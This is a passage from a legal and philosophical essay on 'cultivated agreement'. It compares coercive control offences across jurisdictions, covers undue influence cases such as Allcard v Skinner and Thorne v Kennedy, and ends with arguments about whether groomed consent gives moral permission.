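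| Fault element | Knew, or ought to have known, that the effect would be serious | Intended harm or was reckless about it | Intended to coerce or control | None, if the behaviour had the effect |
| Defence | Believed he was acting in her best interests, and behaved reasonably | Behaved reasonably | Behaved reasonably | No separate defence, but the interference must be unreasonable |
| Maximum penalty | 5 years | 14 years | 7 years | None for the control itself |

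### Proving a pattern

A coercive control charge can cover years of behaviour, most of it lawful if taken one act at a time, whereas an assault charge concerns a specific incident. The coercive control offence therefore suits cases of cultivated agreement, in which each request may have been small and the victim may have agreed to all of them.

The New South Wales Act has the most detailed rules on how a court should handle such a charge. Prosecutors must describe the kinds of behaviour and the period over which it occurred, but can leave out details they would have to give if they charged an incident separately. The jury considers all the behaviour together. It must be sure that there was a course of abusive conduct, but it doesn't have to be sure of the particulars of any one incident. A jury could therefore convict a man on evidence that he regularly took his wife's pay, even if she could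 not remember what happened in any given week.

The Judicial Commission of NSW's *Abusive behaviour towards intimate partners*, a model direction for judges to give juries, notes that the rule against double jeopardy still applies. If prosecutors include an assault in a coercive control charge and the jury acquits, they cannot charge that assault separately afterwards.

Scotland defines behaviour broadly to include what a person says, what they deliberately leave unsaid and what they do through somebody else. The *Domestic Abuse (Scotland) Act 2018 Explanatory Notes* (2018) give the example of a man who deliberately fails to pass on messages from his partner's friends or family. She might conclude that her friends had lost interest in her and stop seeing them, by what looks like her own choice.

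### Effects on the victim

The English offence requires that the behaviour actually make the victim fear violence on at least two occasions, or cause her "serious alarm or distress" that has a substantial adverse effect on her usual day-to-day activities. The second test requires both the alarm or distress and the effect on her activities. A woman who is very unhappy but carries on as before does not meet it, and neither does one who calmly gives up her job because her husband has persuaded her that she should.

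In Scotland, behaviour is abusive if it is violent, threatening or intimidating, or if its purpose or likely effect is to make the partner dependent or subordinate, isolate her from sources of support, control or monitor her daily activities, restrict her freedom of action, or frighten, humiliate, degrade or punish her. The prosecution does not have to prove that any of these effects occurred. The list of effects is much closer than the English test to Stark's idea of a crime against liberty.

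In Scotland, making someone dependent is criminal only if a reasonable person would also think the behaviour likely to cause physical or psychological harm, which includes fear, alarm and distress. The Explanatory Notes say that the court should consider the particular victim, including any vulnerability, so a man cannot excuse himself by arguing that a more resilient woman would not have been harmed.

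The New South Wales offence also depends on the behaviour's likely effect. Under the model jury direction, the prosecution does not have to prove what the other person thought or how the behaviour actually affected her. The likely effect must be fear of violence or a serious impact on her capacity to carry out her ordinary activities, so distress is not necessary. This makes the offence easier to apply when the victim is contented but can no longer do much without permission.

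California's current wording, reproduced on Public.Law's *Family Code section 6320*, describes coercive control as behaviour that "in purpose or effect unreasonably interferes with a person's free will and personal liberty". The statute treats this as one way of "disturbing the peace" of the other person, which it defines as destroying their mental or emotional calm. It says that conduct that disturbs the peace "includes" coercive control, which suggests that proof of coercive control is enough. A judge who also required proof of lost calm would exclude victims who felt content, much as English law does.

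### What the controller must know or intend

English law has the least demanding fault element of the three offences. This element is met if the defendant knew that his behaviour would have a serious effect, or if a reasonable person with the same information would have known. A man who never thought about his wife's distress can therefore commit the offence. Section 76 does not define controlling behaviour. The definition used by the Office for National Statistics (ONS) refers to acts "designed to" make a person subordinate or dependent, which suggests a purpose that the section does not require.

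Scottish prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended to cause harm or was reckless about it. The Explanatory Notes give the example of a person who persistently demeans a partner and then says he meant no harm. He still meets this condition if the court finds that he was at least reckless.

New South Wales requires an intention to coerce or control. In many cases this will be the hardest of the three mental elements to prove, but it doesn't require an intention to harm. A husband who sincerely thinks his wife will be happier if he makes all her decisions still intends to control her, so he would meet this element of the offence. In Scotland he might escape conviction because he neither meant to hurt her nor was reckless about it. An English court would ask whether he ought to have seen how distressed she was.

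Jurors in New South Wales can infer the intention to control from what the defendant did, and the prosecution need only prove that intention for the course of conduct as a whole. An affectionate message or a gift can therefore be part of the course of conduct even if the defendant did not send it in order to control anyone.

California's law does not require intention if the behaviour had the necessary effect. This is easier to justify in a civil law, because a restraining order is meant to protect the applicant from further harm, and the respondent does not go to prison for what he has already done.

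### Best interests, reasonableness and children under 16

Section 76 provides a defence if the defendant believed he was acting in the other person's best interests and his behaviour was reasonable in all the circumstances. A wife could use it if she took away her husband's bank cards because dementia had made him an easy target for fraud, even though she knew how much this upset him. She would need only enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution would then have to disprove the defence beyond reasonable doubt. The defence does not cover behaviour that makes the other person fear violence.

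A sincere belief does not excuse everything, because the behaviour must also be reasonable. Even if Stuart Gray had really believed that the girl who lived with him needed an angel's protection, a jury would have had to consider whether it was reasonable to control every aspect of her daily life.

Agreement is also relevant to this defence, although the defence does not mention consent. If a man with a gambling problem asks his wife to keep his wages from him, his request is good evidence that she is behaving reasonably. It is much weaker evidence if she spent a year convincing him that he could not be trusted with money, so a court cannot assess the request properly without asking how he came to make it. The same issue arises under the reasonableness defences in Scotland and New South Wales, where the prosecution must also disprove the defence once there is enough evidence to raise it.

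A person responsible for a child under 16 also cannot commit the English offence against that child. Parents have to decide where young children go, whom they see and what they spend, and these decisions often distress the children. The Children and Young Persons Act 1933 already makes it a crime to treat a child in one's care cruelly.

The exclusion depends on responsibility as well as age. A man who controls his 15-year-old girlfriend can commit the section 76 offence if he has no responsibility for her, and a father can commit it against his 17-year-old daughter. But a stepfather who looks after a girl and starts isolating her when she is 12 cannot commit it against her until she turns 16. In a case like *R v C*, where the abuse began when the girl was five, a section 76 charge would not cover the years in which the abuser established his control. Scotland and New South Wales do not need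 the exclusion because their offences apply only to partners and former partners.

### One couple under four laws

Suppose Anna moves in with Ben. He says he worries about her, so she agrees to share her phone's location with him. She pays her wages into his account because he says he is better with money, and he gives her a weekly allowance. He keeps telling her that her friends look down on her, and within a year she has stopped seeing them. He has never hit or threatened her. When her sister asks, Anna says she is happy and made all these decisions herself.

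Ben's behaviour is fairly typical of what police record. The *Coercive Control Monitoring Report* (2026) from BOCSAR, the state's crime statistics bureau, analysed 473 incidents of coercive control that New South Wales police recorded between July 2024 and December 2025. Harassment, monitoring or tracking featured in 56% of them, financial abuse in 52%, social isolation or cultural abuse in 44%, and physical violence in 30%.

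In England, Ben is probably not guilty. His behaviour looks controlling and he and Anna are in an intimate relationship, but she does not fear violence and is not distressed. Her agreement is no defence, but because she is also content, an essential element of the offence is missing.

A small change in the facts could reverse that result. Suppose Anna has come to dread Ben's questions about what she spends, checks her phone all evening and has given up a class to avoid arguments. She still says she agreed to everything. A jury could find serious distress and a substantial effect on her daily life. It would then have to decide what Ben ought to have known. If Anna hid her distress well, a reasonable person with his information might not have noticed it.

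Anna might also be content for years and become distressed only after leaving Ben, when she realises what he did. The definition of personal connection includes former partners, so the end of the relationship would not prevent a charge. But section 76 does not specify whether distress that comes from looking back is enough. Ben would have a good argument that it is not, because his behaviour had no serious effect on her at the time.

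Scottish prosecutors would have a better case against Ben on the original facts. Taking the wages made Anna dependent on him, losing her friends isolated her, and sharing her location let him monitor her. The Explanatory Notes give similar examples, though their wording, "preventing" a victim from having money and "not allowing" visits from friends, suggests an unwilling victim. The Act does not require the victim to be unwilling. Prosecutors would still have to show that harm was likely and that Ben intended it or was reckless about it. His lawyer could present evidence that Anna was happy, because the Act allows evidence of the actual effects but does not require it.

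In New South Wales, the case would probably depend on Ben's intention. The Act lists tracking, isolation and unreasonable restrictions on a partner's access to her income as behaviour that may be abusive. A reasonable person could well think that a woman with no friends and little money would find it hard to lead an ordinary life. Ben would say that he wanted to keep her safe and save for a house. His remarks about her friends are the best evidence against him, because they served neither purpose.

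In California, nothing would happen while Anna was content, because she would have no reason to ask for an order. If she left and then applied for one, the judge could rely on the effect of Ben's behaviour, whatever he intended. The reference to "free will" is closer to a test of consent than anything in the three offences, and Ben would certainly argue that Anna had acted freely. She could answer that what he told her about her friends had interfered with her free will, but she would also have to show that the interference was unreasonable.

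The offences also require a particular kind of relationship. Thurman Arnold's *Newly amended Family Code section 6320*, a law firm's commentary, notes that the California rule covers only people in certain relationships, such as family members, current and former dating partners, and people who share a household. If Ben were Anna's manager or church leader and had no other tie to her, none of the three offences would apply. It is also doubtful that a person can have a "personal connection" with a companion chatbot in the legal sense.

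### Recorded offences, charges and convictions

Police in England and Wales recorded 56,123 coercive control offences in the year to March 2026, according to the ONS. *Coercive control offences have almost doubled in the past year* (Jacques, 2019) reported 9,053 for the year to March 2018. The ONS says that better recognition by the police may explain recent rises, so the increase does not show that coercive control has become more common. The official crime survey cannot provide an estimate of how common it is either, because its questions do not fully match the offence.

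Charges that reached a first hearing in a magistrates' court also rose, from 198 in 2016 to 4,955 in 2024, with 3,149 in the first half of 2025, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Rise in coercive control charges marks a decade of progress*. The table below compares some of these figures with the offences the police recorded. The last row assumes that the second half of 2025 was like the first.

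| Offences recorded, year to March | Charges, previous calendar year | Charges as a share of offences |
|---|---|---|
| 9,053 (2018) | 798 | 9% |
| 17,616 (2019) | 1,165 | 7% |
| 43,774 (2023) | 2,424 | 6% |
| 56,123 (2026) | about 6,300 | 11% |

These percentages are rough, because the periods do not match exactly and the police and prosecutors count different things. They suggest that charging at first failed to keep up with recording and has since improved. Shepton Mallet Nub News, a local news site, also reported that about 6% of offences recorded in the year to March 2023 led to a charge. A witness told a committee of the UK Parliament that prosecutions rose from 3,000 in 2023-24 to 5,300 in 2024-25.

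Conviction figures are less satisfactory. Avon and Somerset Police's *Controlling or Coercive Behaviour* (2025), a response to a request for the number of successful prosecutions each year, instead lists charges or summonses, starting with 7 in 2016 and 31 in 2017. Shepton Mallet Nub News, citing government data, puts the national conviction rate at between 52% and 60% of those charged. ONS's *Domestic abuse in England and Wales overview* (2026) gives a rate of 73.1% for all domestic abuse prosecutions in the year to March 2026. Coercive control may be harder to prove than other domestic abuse, but the two rates come from different data, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

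Scottish police recorded 39,711 crimes and offences involving domestic abuse in 2024-25. Caithness Business' *Domestic abuse recorded by the police in Scotland, 2024-25* (2026) reports that 37% were common assault, followed by threatening and abusive behaviour and crimes against public justice at 14% each. The 2018 offence therefore made up at most 14%, or about 5,600 crimes. These figures count recorded crimes, so they do not show how many people were convicted.

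Police and prosecutors in New South Wales brought only 22 charges of coercive control in 18 months, from the 473 incidents and a few other cases. By the end of December 2025, one charge had ended in a finding of guilt, prosecutors had withdrawn four, and 17 were still before the courts. The offender received an intensive correction order, a prison sentence served in the community.

BOCSAR also found that 56% of these reports led to no charges. In another 39%, police charged the suspect only with other offences, most often intimidation or stalking, or assault. Only two people faced a coercive control charge alone.

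In SBS's *Why landmark coercive control laws have only led to a handful of charges*, advocates called the legal threshold for a charge "incredibly high". The intention requirement may be part of the reason, and the Act orders a review to consider whether recklessness should be enough. The NSW Department of Communities and Justice's *Crimes Legislation Amendment (Coercive Control) Act 2022 Interim Report* (2024) scheduled the first review to start in July 2026. It also recorded complaints that victims had difficulty reporting coercive control to the police, a problem that changing the intention requirement would not fix.

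The New South Wales offence is also new. England and Wales had only 198 charges in 2016, the first full year of their offence, and the annual figure grew 25-fold over the next eight years. Relative to population, New South Wales has been charging people at about half the 2016 rate in England and Wales, a much smaller difference than the one between the totals. Nobody can yet say how much of the shortfall is due to the wording of section 54D.

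### Whether coercive control should be a crime

Legislators keep creating these offences. Queensland passed one in 2024, and it took effect in May 2025. Its maximum sentence is 14 years, twice that in New South Wales. Several researchers who take coercive control seriously doubt that making it a crime is wise.

Julia Tolmie, a New Zealand law professor, argued in 2018 that a coercive control offence is difficult to put into practice. Police and courts are used to dealing with incidents, and to recognise a pattern they need to understand how small acts fit together within one relationship. Without that understanding, they may ignore the control or blame the wrong person. The New South Wales figures partly support her argument. Coercive control was the only offence in 41% of the events police recorded, and the new law should add most in those cases, but nearly all the coercive control charges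 accompanied charges for other crimes.

Many critics worry that police will mistake a victim for the abuser. A woman who hides her husband's keys, checks his messages or hits back can look controlling to an officer who does not know the history. A spokesperson for Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity, told Shepton Mallet Nub News that the system turns many victims of coercive control into offenders. The New South Wales Act requires its reviewers to examine this risk. All 22 people charged there so far were men, although women were the alleged offenders in 25 of the 473 incidents. That is mildly reassuring, but police may also misidentify victims when they seek protective orders or lay assault charges, which these figures do not cover.

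Leigh Goodmark, an American law professor, objects more generally to relying on criminal law to address domestic violence. In *Decriminalizing Domestic Violence* (2018), she argues that decades of arrests and prosecutions in the United States have not clearly reduced the violence and have done great harm to poor people and minorities. She would put more effort into economic help, public health and work within communities. In New South Wales, three of the 22 people charged were Aboriginal, while Aboriginal people make up about 4% of the population. Three people are too few to establish a bias, but the figure is worth monitoring.

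In their 2019 article, Sandra Walklate and Kate Fitz-Gibbon doubt that more law will help the women it is meant for. They think it may fail these women again, because the police and courts that handled violence badly will also handle the new offence.

Supporters reply that the old law was bad for victims too, because it didn't treat non-violent control as a crime. According to an official explanation of Ireland's offence in the records of the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2023), control can be as harmful as violence because it abuses the "unique trust" of an intimate relationship, and a specific offence sends a clear message that such control is criminal. Nicole Jacobs, the Domestic Abuse Commissioner for England and Wales, agrees that the system needs major reform, but in *Shifting the scales* she describes criminal justice as potentially "transformative" for victims.

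When the victim's agreement was cultivated, the argument about a clear message is stronger than it may sound. The Crown Prosecution Service published accounts from two women abused by the same man. Maggie said he had been so nice at the start that she thought he was "just looking out for me", and she did not know that his behaviour could be a crime. Sophia thought she was being overly dramatic until she went to the police and saw the list of charges. For both women, the offence's existence helped correct a false picture of the relationship. But the man had also raped or sexually assaulted them, and was convicted of rape as well as coercive control, so their cases do not show how well the offence works when control is the only wrong.

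Prosecutors can also bring a criminal charge without the victim asking for one. This matters because a woman who still believes what her partner has told her about himself is unlikely to apply for a restraining order. The Crown Prosecution Service encourages prosecutors not to rely solely on her testimony, and messages, bank records and relatives can all provide evidence. But prosecutors may then be acting against the wishes of an adult who says she chose her way of life. In England they must also prove that she suffered serious alarm or distress, or feared violence, which is hard if she denies it.

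The critics are right that the offence depends heavily on the people who enforce it, but their case for having no offence at all is weaker. Charges in England and Wales have risen a great deal, and control is serious enough to punish, even without an assault, when threats or deprivation have left someone afraid to refuse. Removing the English requirement of distress would be harder to justify than keeping the offence, because the law would then cover couples who have freely chosen an unusual way to live as well as cases like Anna's, and the police would have to tell them apart.

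*Coercive Control Legislation*, the California Law Review note, proposes another route, in which survivors sue in tort for the harm done to them. The survivor would decide whether to sue, so she would have more control over the case than in a prosecution. If she still thought her agreement was her own, she could leave it unchallenged. But she would need money or a willing lawyer to bring the claim, and the abuser would need enough money to make suing worthwhile.

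## Undue influence and agreements between family members

Someone who has signed away a house under another person's influence may want it back more than they want anyone punished. A civil court can undo the transfer without finding that anybody committed a crime. The main doctrine, undue influence, is well suited to cultivated agreement because English judges have asked since at least 1807 how a person's intention "was produced", and not only whether she knew what she was doing. Family courts can also refuse to act on an agreement even when both sides say they want it.

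### A willing gift to a sisterhood

The leading case is *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), and Allen (2022) recounts its history. In 1868 a priest introduced Miss Allcard, aged 26, to an Anglican sisterhood in London that helped the poor. Her father had died that year and left her money. She joined, took a vow of poverty and accepted a rule of obedience, and from 1871 she gave large sums and railway stock to the mother superior. The sisterhood's rules barred her from seeking outside advice without the superior's consent. She left in 1879 to become a Roman Catholic, and in 1885 she sued to recover gifts worth £10,171.

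She lost at trial. The Spectator reported in 1887 that the evidence showed she was unusually intelligent and had taken good advice, though not legal advice. The trial judge focused on when she first learned of the sisterhood's rules, and thought she had accepted them knowingly. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Bowen said judges should instead examine her condition when she made the gifts, and by then she was living under the superior's authority. Even if a person enters a relationship freely, their later decisions within it may not be free.

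Nobody had pressed Miss Allcard to join, and the superior had not kept the money for herself. Lord Justice Lindley attributed everything Miss Allcard did to her own willing submission and "enthusiastic devotion". But the judges held that the gifts could stand only if the superior proved that they came from an independent will, and she could not. Lindley reasoned that influence of this kind seldom leaves proof of its use, so the courts require the person who held it to prove that she did not use it. Miss Allcard still lost her appeal because she had waited about six years after leaving to sue.

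### From trust to a demand for an explanation

The House of Lords set out the modern version of the doctrine in *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), which decided eight appeals together. In seven of them, a wife had offered her share of the family home as security for her husband's business debts and later said he had used undue influence to get her signature. Lord Nicholls gave the main speech.

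On his account, the person challenging a transaction must first show that she placed trust and confidence in the other party, or that he had gained some ascendancy over her. She does not need evidence of this in certain relationships, because the law always assumes that parents have influence over their children, solicitors over their clients and doctors over their patients. Allen adds religious advisers to the list. The law makes no such assumption about a husband and wife, who often give each other large benefits out of affection.

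She must also show that the transaction calls for an explanation, meaning that friendship, family ties, charity or other ordinary motives cannot account for what she did. This test comes from Lindley's judgment in *Allcard*. Lord Nicholls said that without it, the law would treat a child's Christmas present to a parent as suspect and would deserve ridicule. A wife's guarantee of her husband's business debts does not usually call for an explanation, because the family may depend on the business.

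Once she has proved both facts, the evidential burden shifts to the other party, who has to produce evidence that he did not abuse his influence. If he has none, the judge can infer that he did. Lawyers call this a presumption of undue influence, a label that some of the judges thought confusing. She still has to prove her overall case on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely than not to be true.

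He can answer her case by showing that she acted only after "full, free and informed thought". He needs a better explanation the worse the transaction was for her.

### Recipients who meant well

The England and Wales Court of Appeal's decision in *Hammond v Osborn & Anor* (2002) shows how strict the doctrine can be, even with a kind person. Dennis Pritler was a retired teacher of 72 who lived alone. A neighbour, Susan Osborn, found him in distress outside a supermarket and helped him home. She began doing his shopping, later provided two meals a day, and visited him in hospital. Over the next year he several times raised the idea of giving her his savings, and she politely said nothing. In September 1999, back in hospital, he told her to cash in all his investments and keep the money. She did so with the help of her son, who worked for a bank.

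The gift came to £297,005, nearly 92% of the money and investments Pritler could easily draw on. Selling the investments exposed him to a tax bill of almost £50,000, when he had about £27,000 left in cash. He died that November, and a cousin administering his estate sued Mrs Osborn.

The trial judge found that the idea had been entirely Pritler's and that Mrs Osborn had not betrayed his trust. The appeal judges let those findings stand but still set the gift aside. Nobody had told Pritler how much he was giving away, what share of his savings it was or what tax he would owe, so he could not have given the gift informed thought. Sir Martin Nourse said the result would have been the same even if Mrs Osborn's conduct had been unimpeachable. He did not think it had been, because she told the estate's solicitors several lies after Pritler died.

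This is slightly hard to reconcile with *Etridge*, where Lord Nicholls said that undue influence connotes impropriety and means that someone has misused their influence. Nourse reconciled the two by saying that the court presumes misuse until the recipient disproves it. It is therefore more accurate to say that the claimant need not prove a bad motive than that undue influence involves no wrong. A recipient who had good motives but has no evidence that the giver thought independently will still lose.

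### Advice that protects the lender

Mrs Osborn would have had a much better chance of keeping the money if Pritler had first seen a solicitor, because independent advice is the usual way to show that a giver decided freely. Advice can correct a giver's ignorance but may not reduce their dependence on another person. Lord Nicholls accepted that a person can fully understand a gift and still make it under another's influence, so a court has to decide in each case whether the advice freed the giver from that influence.

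Banks cannot know what a husband has said to his wife at home. In *Etridge*, the House of Lords held that when somebody guarantees another person's debts and their relationship is not commercial, the lender must take reasonable steps to make sure the guarantor understands the risks. Banks normally do this by obtaining written confirmation from a solicitor that they have advised the guarantor. The solicitor should see the wife without her husband, explain the debt, warn her that she could lose her home and make clear that the decision is hers.

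The solicitor does not have to establish that a wife is free of her husband's influence. Lord Nicholls thought that such an inquiry would be expensive and inconclusive, and that the questions would outrage many wives.

Lawyers for the wives called the existing system a charade, and Lord Hobhouse had some sympathy with them. He warned that making sure someone understands a document does not ensure that she signs it freely. The compromise protects banks better than it protects women whose husbands control them. If a frightened woman signs after competent advice, the bank can generally enforce its security unless it had reason to suspect something was wrong.

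In *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank* (2025), a woman had borrowed jointly with her partner, and part of the loan was to pay off debts that were his alone. The Supreme Court held that a lender must take the *Etridge* precautions over a joint loan if it can see that more than a trivial part will go towards one partner's debts (Hill, *Undue Influence*, 2025).

### The agreement Ms Thorne's lawyer told her not to sign

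The High Court of Australia's *Thorne v Kennedy* (2017) concerned a woman who ignored excellent advice. The names are pseudonyms. Ms Thorne was a 36-year-old Eastern European living in the Middle East, with no substantial assets. Mr Kennedy was a 67-year-old Australian property developer worth at least 18 million Australian dollars. They met online in 2006. He told her early on that he would marry her if he liked her, but she would have to "sign paper" because his money was for his children. In February 2007 she moved to Australia to live with him.

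The wedding was set for 30 September. Mr Kennedy had told Ms Thorne there would be no wedding unless she signed the agreement. Ten days before the wedding, he drove her to an independent solicitor and waited in the car. She learned the terms only at that meeting. She would get nothing if the couple separated within three years, and $50,000 if they separated later without children, a sum the solicitor called "piteously small". By then her family had flown in and her dress was ready.

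The solicitor told Ms Thorne not to sign the agreement. Ms Thorne understood her to mean that it was the worst agreement the solicitor had ever seen. Ms Thorne signed it four days before the wedding, and in November she signed a nearly identical one, again against advice. The couple separated in August 2011.

The trial judge set both agreements aside. She found that Ms Thorne had been powerless because of six factors together: the difference in wealth, her lack of permanent status in Australia, her reliance on Mr Kennedy "for all things", her attachment to him and hope of having a child, her emotional preparation for the marriage, and how public the wedding was. An appeal court reversed the decision, partly because Ms Thorne had accepted that Mr Kennedy wanted to protect his wealth for his children, and she had cared only about what she would receive if he died first.

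The High Court of Australia restored the trial judge's decision, and five of the seven judges found undue influence. The advice did not make the agreements binding because it did not change her situation. She still had no visa, home or income without him, and he would accept only minor changes to the terms. The judges treated her signing against advice as possible evidence of influence, since a person free to refuse would be unlikely to accept terms she knew to be so bad.

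Justice Gordon agreed that the agreements should be set aside, but not that Ms Thorne's will had been impaired. Ms Thorne correctly believed that she had to sign or lose the relationship, and in Justice Gordon's view, a correct judgement about poor options is evidence that a person's mind is working freely. Justice Gordon relied instead on unconscionable conduct, a separate doctrine that applies when one party is at a special disadvantage and the other, who knows or ought to know this, unfairly exploits it. The other six judges also found unconscionable conduct.

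The disagreement matches the difference between grooming, which shapes what a person wants, and the kind of control Evan Stark described, which limits what she can do. Gordon's description fits most of the facts better, because Mr Kennedy mainly controlled Ms Thorne's options. But it is weakened by the finding that, even after the solicitor's warnings, Ms Thorne never considered that Mr Kennedy might leave her.

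The court set aside the agreements but did not itself award Ms Thorne any money. She could then continue her claim for $1.1 million in property and a further $104,000 in maintenance.

Prenuptial and post-nuptial agreements do not bind English divorce courts. The Supreme Court held in *Radmacher v Granatino* (2010) that courts should give effect to such an agreement if both people entered it freely and with a full appreciation of its implications, unless it would be unfair to hold them to it. A court would have applied that test to Sally Challen's post-nuptial agreement if she and her husband had divorced.

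### Sex with a doctor in return for drugs

Undue influence applies to gifts and contracts, but in *Norberg v Wynrib* (1992) the Supreme Court of Canada used similar reasoning in a claim about sex. When Laura Norberg's elderly doctor, Morris Wynrib, realised she was addicted to painkillers, he offered to keep supplying her if she had sexual contact with him. She went elsewhere at first, but came back when her other sources ran out. She later sued him.

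All the judges found in her favour, but they disagreed about her consent. Justice La Forest, writing for three of the six, held that her consent had no legal effect, so the doctor had committed battery, the civil wrong of touching someone without consent. Under the test he borrowed from the law on unfair bargains, a court should ask whether there was a marked inequality of power, often within a relationship of dependence, and whether the stronger person exploited it. Justice McLachlin, with one colleague, held that the doctor had broken his duty to put his patient's interests first, whether or not she had consented. Justice Sopinka thought she had consented but held the doctor liable for failing to treat her addiction.

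The advantage of La Forest's approach is that a court can accept that Ms Norberg knew what she was doing and still find that Dr Wynrib had no right to offer her the bargain. Its weakness is that "exploitation" depends on a judge's sense of what the community finds acceptable. McLachlin's approach is more predictable, but it protects only people in relationships that already carry a duty of loyalty.

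The same court later held in *Non-Marine Underwriters v Scalera* (2000) that a defendant sued for sexual battery has to prove that the plaintiff consented, whereas in a criminal trial the prosecution has to prove that the complainant did not.

### Parents who agree about their children

After a separation, a mother who is afraid of the father may agree to living or contact arrangements for their children that she thinks are unsafe. Practice Direction 12J, which applies to family cases in England and Wales where domestic abuse may be an issue, therefore requires judges to scrutinise any proposed order, including one that both parents have agreed to. A judge should not normally make an order by consent until the initial safeguarding checks are complete, both parents are in court, and an officer of the family court advisory service has spoken to each of them separately. The judge can skip these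 steps only if satisfied that there is no risk of harm to the child or the other parent.

The separate conversation gives a frightened parent a chance to speak, much like the solicitor's meeting in *Etridge*. But the judge must decide whether the arrangement is good for the child. Parents cannot settle that by agreement, so the judge does not have to decide whether the frightened parent's agreement was genuine.

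If one parent alleges abuse, the judge may hold a hearing to decide what happened. Courts used to ask the parent for a table of dated incidents, which suited a few assaults better than years of control. In *Re H-N* (2021), the Court of Appeal said that this method could hide a pattern of behaviour, and that courts should normally treat an allegation of coercive control as the main issue. It also told family courts not to import criminal definitions, because their task is to assess risk rather than guilt, and cautioned that selfish or stubborn behaviour is not always abuse.

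The Court of Appeal has since limited these hearings, saying in *K v K* (2022) that a judge should hold one only if the allegations are relevant to what the court has to decide about the child's welfare.

In October 2025 the British government announced that it would repeal the statutory presumption that a parent's involvement is good for a child. Some parents may have agreed to contact because they expected a judge to order it anyway, so the repeal could affect what parents feel able to refuse.

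### Adults who have capacity but are not free

The High Court can also protect vulnerable adults under its inherent jurisdiction, a power that judges developed without a statute. In *DL v A Local Authority* (2012), a man in his fifties lived with his elderly parents. The council alleged that he was aggressive, controlled who could visit them, and put pressure on his father to transfer the house to him and on his mother to move into a care home.

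The Mental Capacity Act 2005 did not cover the parents, because it applies to people who cannot make a decision owing to an impairment of the mind or brain. The son argued that the Act had left no room for the older power. The Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that judges can still help adults who have capacity but cannot choose freely because of constraint, coercion or undue influence, and that the aim is to restore their autonomy. An injunction against the son fits that aim because it stops the pressure and leaves the parents to decide.

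Orders against the vulnerable person are much harder to defend. In *Southend-on-Sea Borough Council v Meyers* (2019), a High Court judge stopped a 97-year-old man from living with his son, whose behaviour had led carers to withdraw. The father had capacity and wanted to stay with his son. Such an order may save a life, but it puts the father under the court's control instead of his son's.

### Lighter proof, lighter consequences and a time limit

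The police investigated Mrs Osborn but nobody brought charges, and a prosecutor would probably have struggled to prove a crime. She still had to return nearly £300,000. A civil judge needs only to find undue influence more likely than not, while a jury must be sure of guilt, and the judge can hold a defendant's lack of explanation against them. These rules are easier to accept because the defendant usually only has to return what they received, whereas a conviction for coercive control can mean prison.

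As with other voidable agreements, a person can lose the right to undo the transaction by affirming it or by waiting too long. In *The Lindsay Petroleum Company v Hurd and Others* (1874), the Privy Council said that judges should consider how long the delay lasted and whether anything that happened during it might make it unjust to grant or refuse relief. By contrast, English law sets no time limit for prosecuting rape, and the complainant in *Taylor* described events from more than 25 years earlier.

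The rule on delay protects people who have spent the money in good faith, but it can be harsh where someone has cultivated the agreement, because leaving a relationship does not immediately change what a person believes. According to The Spectator, for example, Miss Allcard's first Catholic director dissuaded her from reclaiming her money, so the influence of a second religious adviser may have helped to defeat her claim against the first. A fairer rule would measure the delay from when she could judge the gifts independently, which may be later than the day she left.

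### Whether the courts override adult choice

Dennis Pritler never asked for his money back. He had thought about the gift for nearly a year, and he chose the person who was looking after him. The judgment benefited his cousins. Allen describes an Australian case that goes further. In *Hartigan v International Society for Krishna* (2002), a woman gave her family home to the founders of a Hare Krishna community after reading scriptures about giving. The founders had told her that the gift was too large and that she had misunderstood the teaching. The judge found undue influence even though there was no sign that they had exploited her. Allen criticizes modern courts for paying too little attention to beliefs that the giver once accepted freely.

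Bowen answered this objection in *Allcard* by describing the rule as "a fetter placed on the conscience of the recipient", not a limit on what the giver may do. Miss Allcard could give away everything she owned, as long as she first had a real opportunity to take outside advice and think independently. Lord Nicholls likewise said that a wife may enter a financially unwise transaction for her own reasons, and that her solicitor cannot veto it.

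This is a good answer while the giver is alive, because she can let the gift stand or make it again after taking advice. It is much less convincing after she dies, because she can no longer repeat the gift and her relatives decide whether to sue. It also does little for a giver whose devotion lasts. She may listen to a lawyer, reject the advice and find, as in *Thorne*, that a court treats the rejection as a sign of influence.

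The risk is smaller than it sounds, because the judges in *Thorne* did not rely on the rejected advice alone. They also relied on the extreme terms, the hurry Mr Kennedy had created, and the fact that Ms Thorne had nowhere else to go. A court has little reason to doubt that a woman's refusal of advice was her own decision if she made a moderate gift after taking time to reflect and could manage without the recipient's support.

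## Why cultivated agreement might lack force, and the objections

Judges disagree about whether undue influence is a defect in the giver's will or a limit on what the recipient may in conscience keep. Behind this disagreement is a more general question about whether a person who cultivates someone's agreement gains any permission from it. One argument that he gains none runs as follows:

1. Consent gives permission only if it expresses the person's own choice.
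2. A choice is her own only if she was free when she agreed and also free in how she came to want what she agreed to.
3. If the person who benefits has cultivated her agreement over a long time, he has taken away that freedom.
4. He therefore gains no permission from her agreement.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one premise. The first is fairly secure, but the second sets a standard nobody could meet, and the third is false of much ordinary affection.

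### Whether permission requires a choice

In *Sexual Agency and Sexual Wrongs*, the philosophers Rees and Ichikawa (2024) call consent valid when it gives genuine moral permission. Few people would dispute that agreement under enough duress gives no such permission.

Philosophers dispute whether consent is a state of mind, such as an intention, or an act of communication. If it is communication, a spoken "yes" might give permission whatever the speaker privately chose. One practical reason to think so is that people have to rely on what others tell them, and contract law often protects someone who reasonably relies on a signature. But a cultivator can hardly claim that protection, since he knows how he got the "yes". According to Rees and Ichikawa, most people who see consent as communication also require a matching state of mind, because otherwise a person could consent by accident.

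### The history of a choice

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in the 1970s that whether a person acts freely does not depend on how she came to want something. In his view, she acts freely if she identifies with the desire she acts on.

Suppose, however, that a man secretly gives a woman a drug that makes her want, wholeheartedly, to give him her house. She signs the papers and approves of her generosity. Hardly anyone would say he may keep the house, although the only thing wrong with her state of mind when she signed was its cause. So the way an agreement came about affects its force at least sometimes.

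The second premise goes much further and leads to a regress. A woman who freely forms a wish to marry does so on the basis of values she already has. Those values also have a history, which goes back to a childhood in which she chose nothing. If consent required every earlier stage to be free, nobody could consent to anything.

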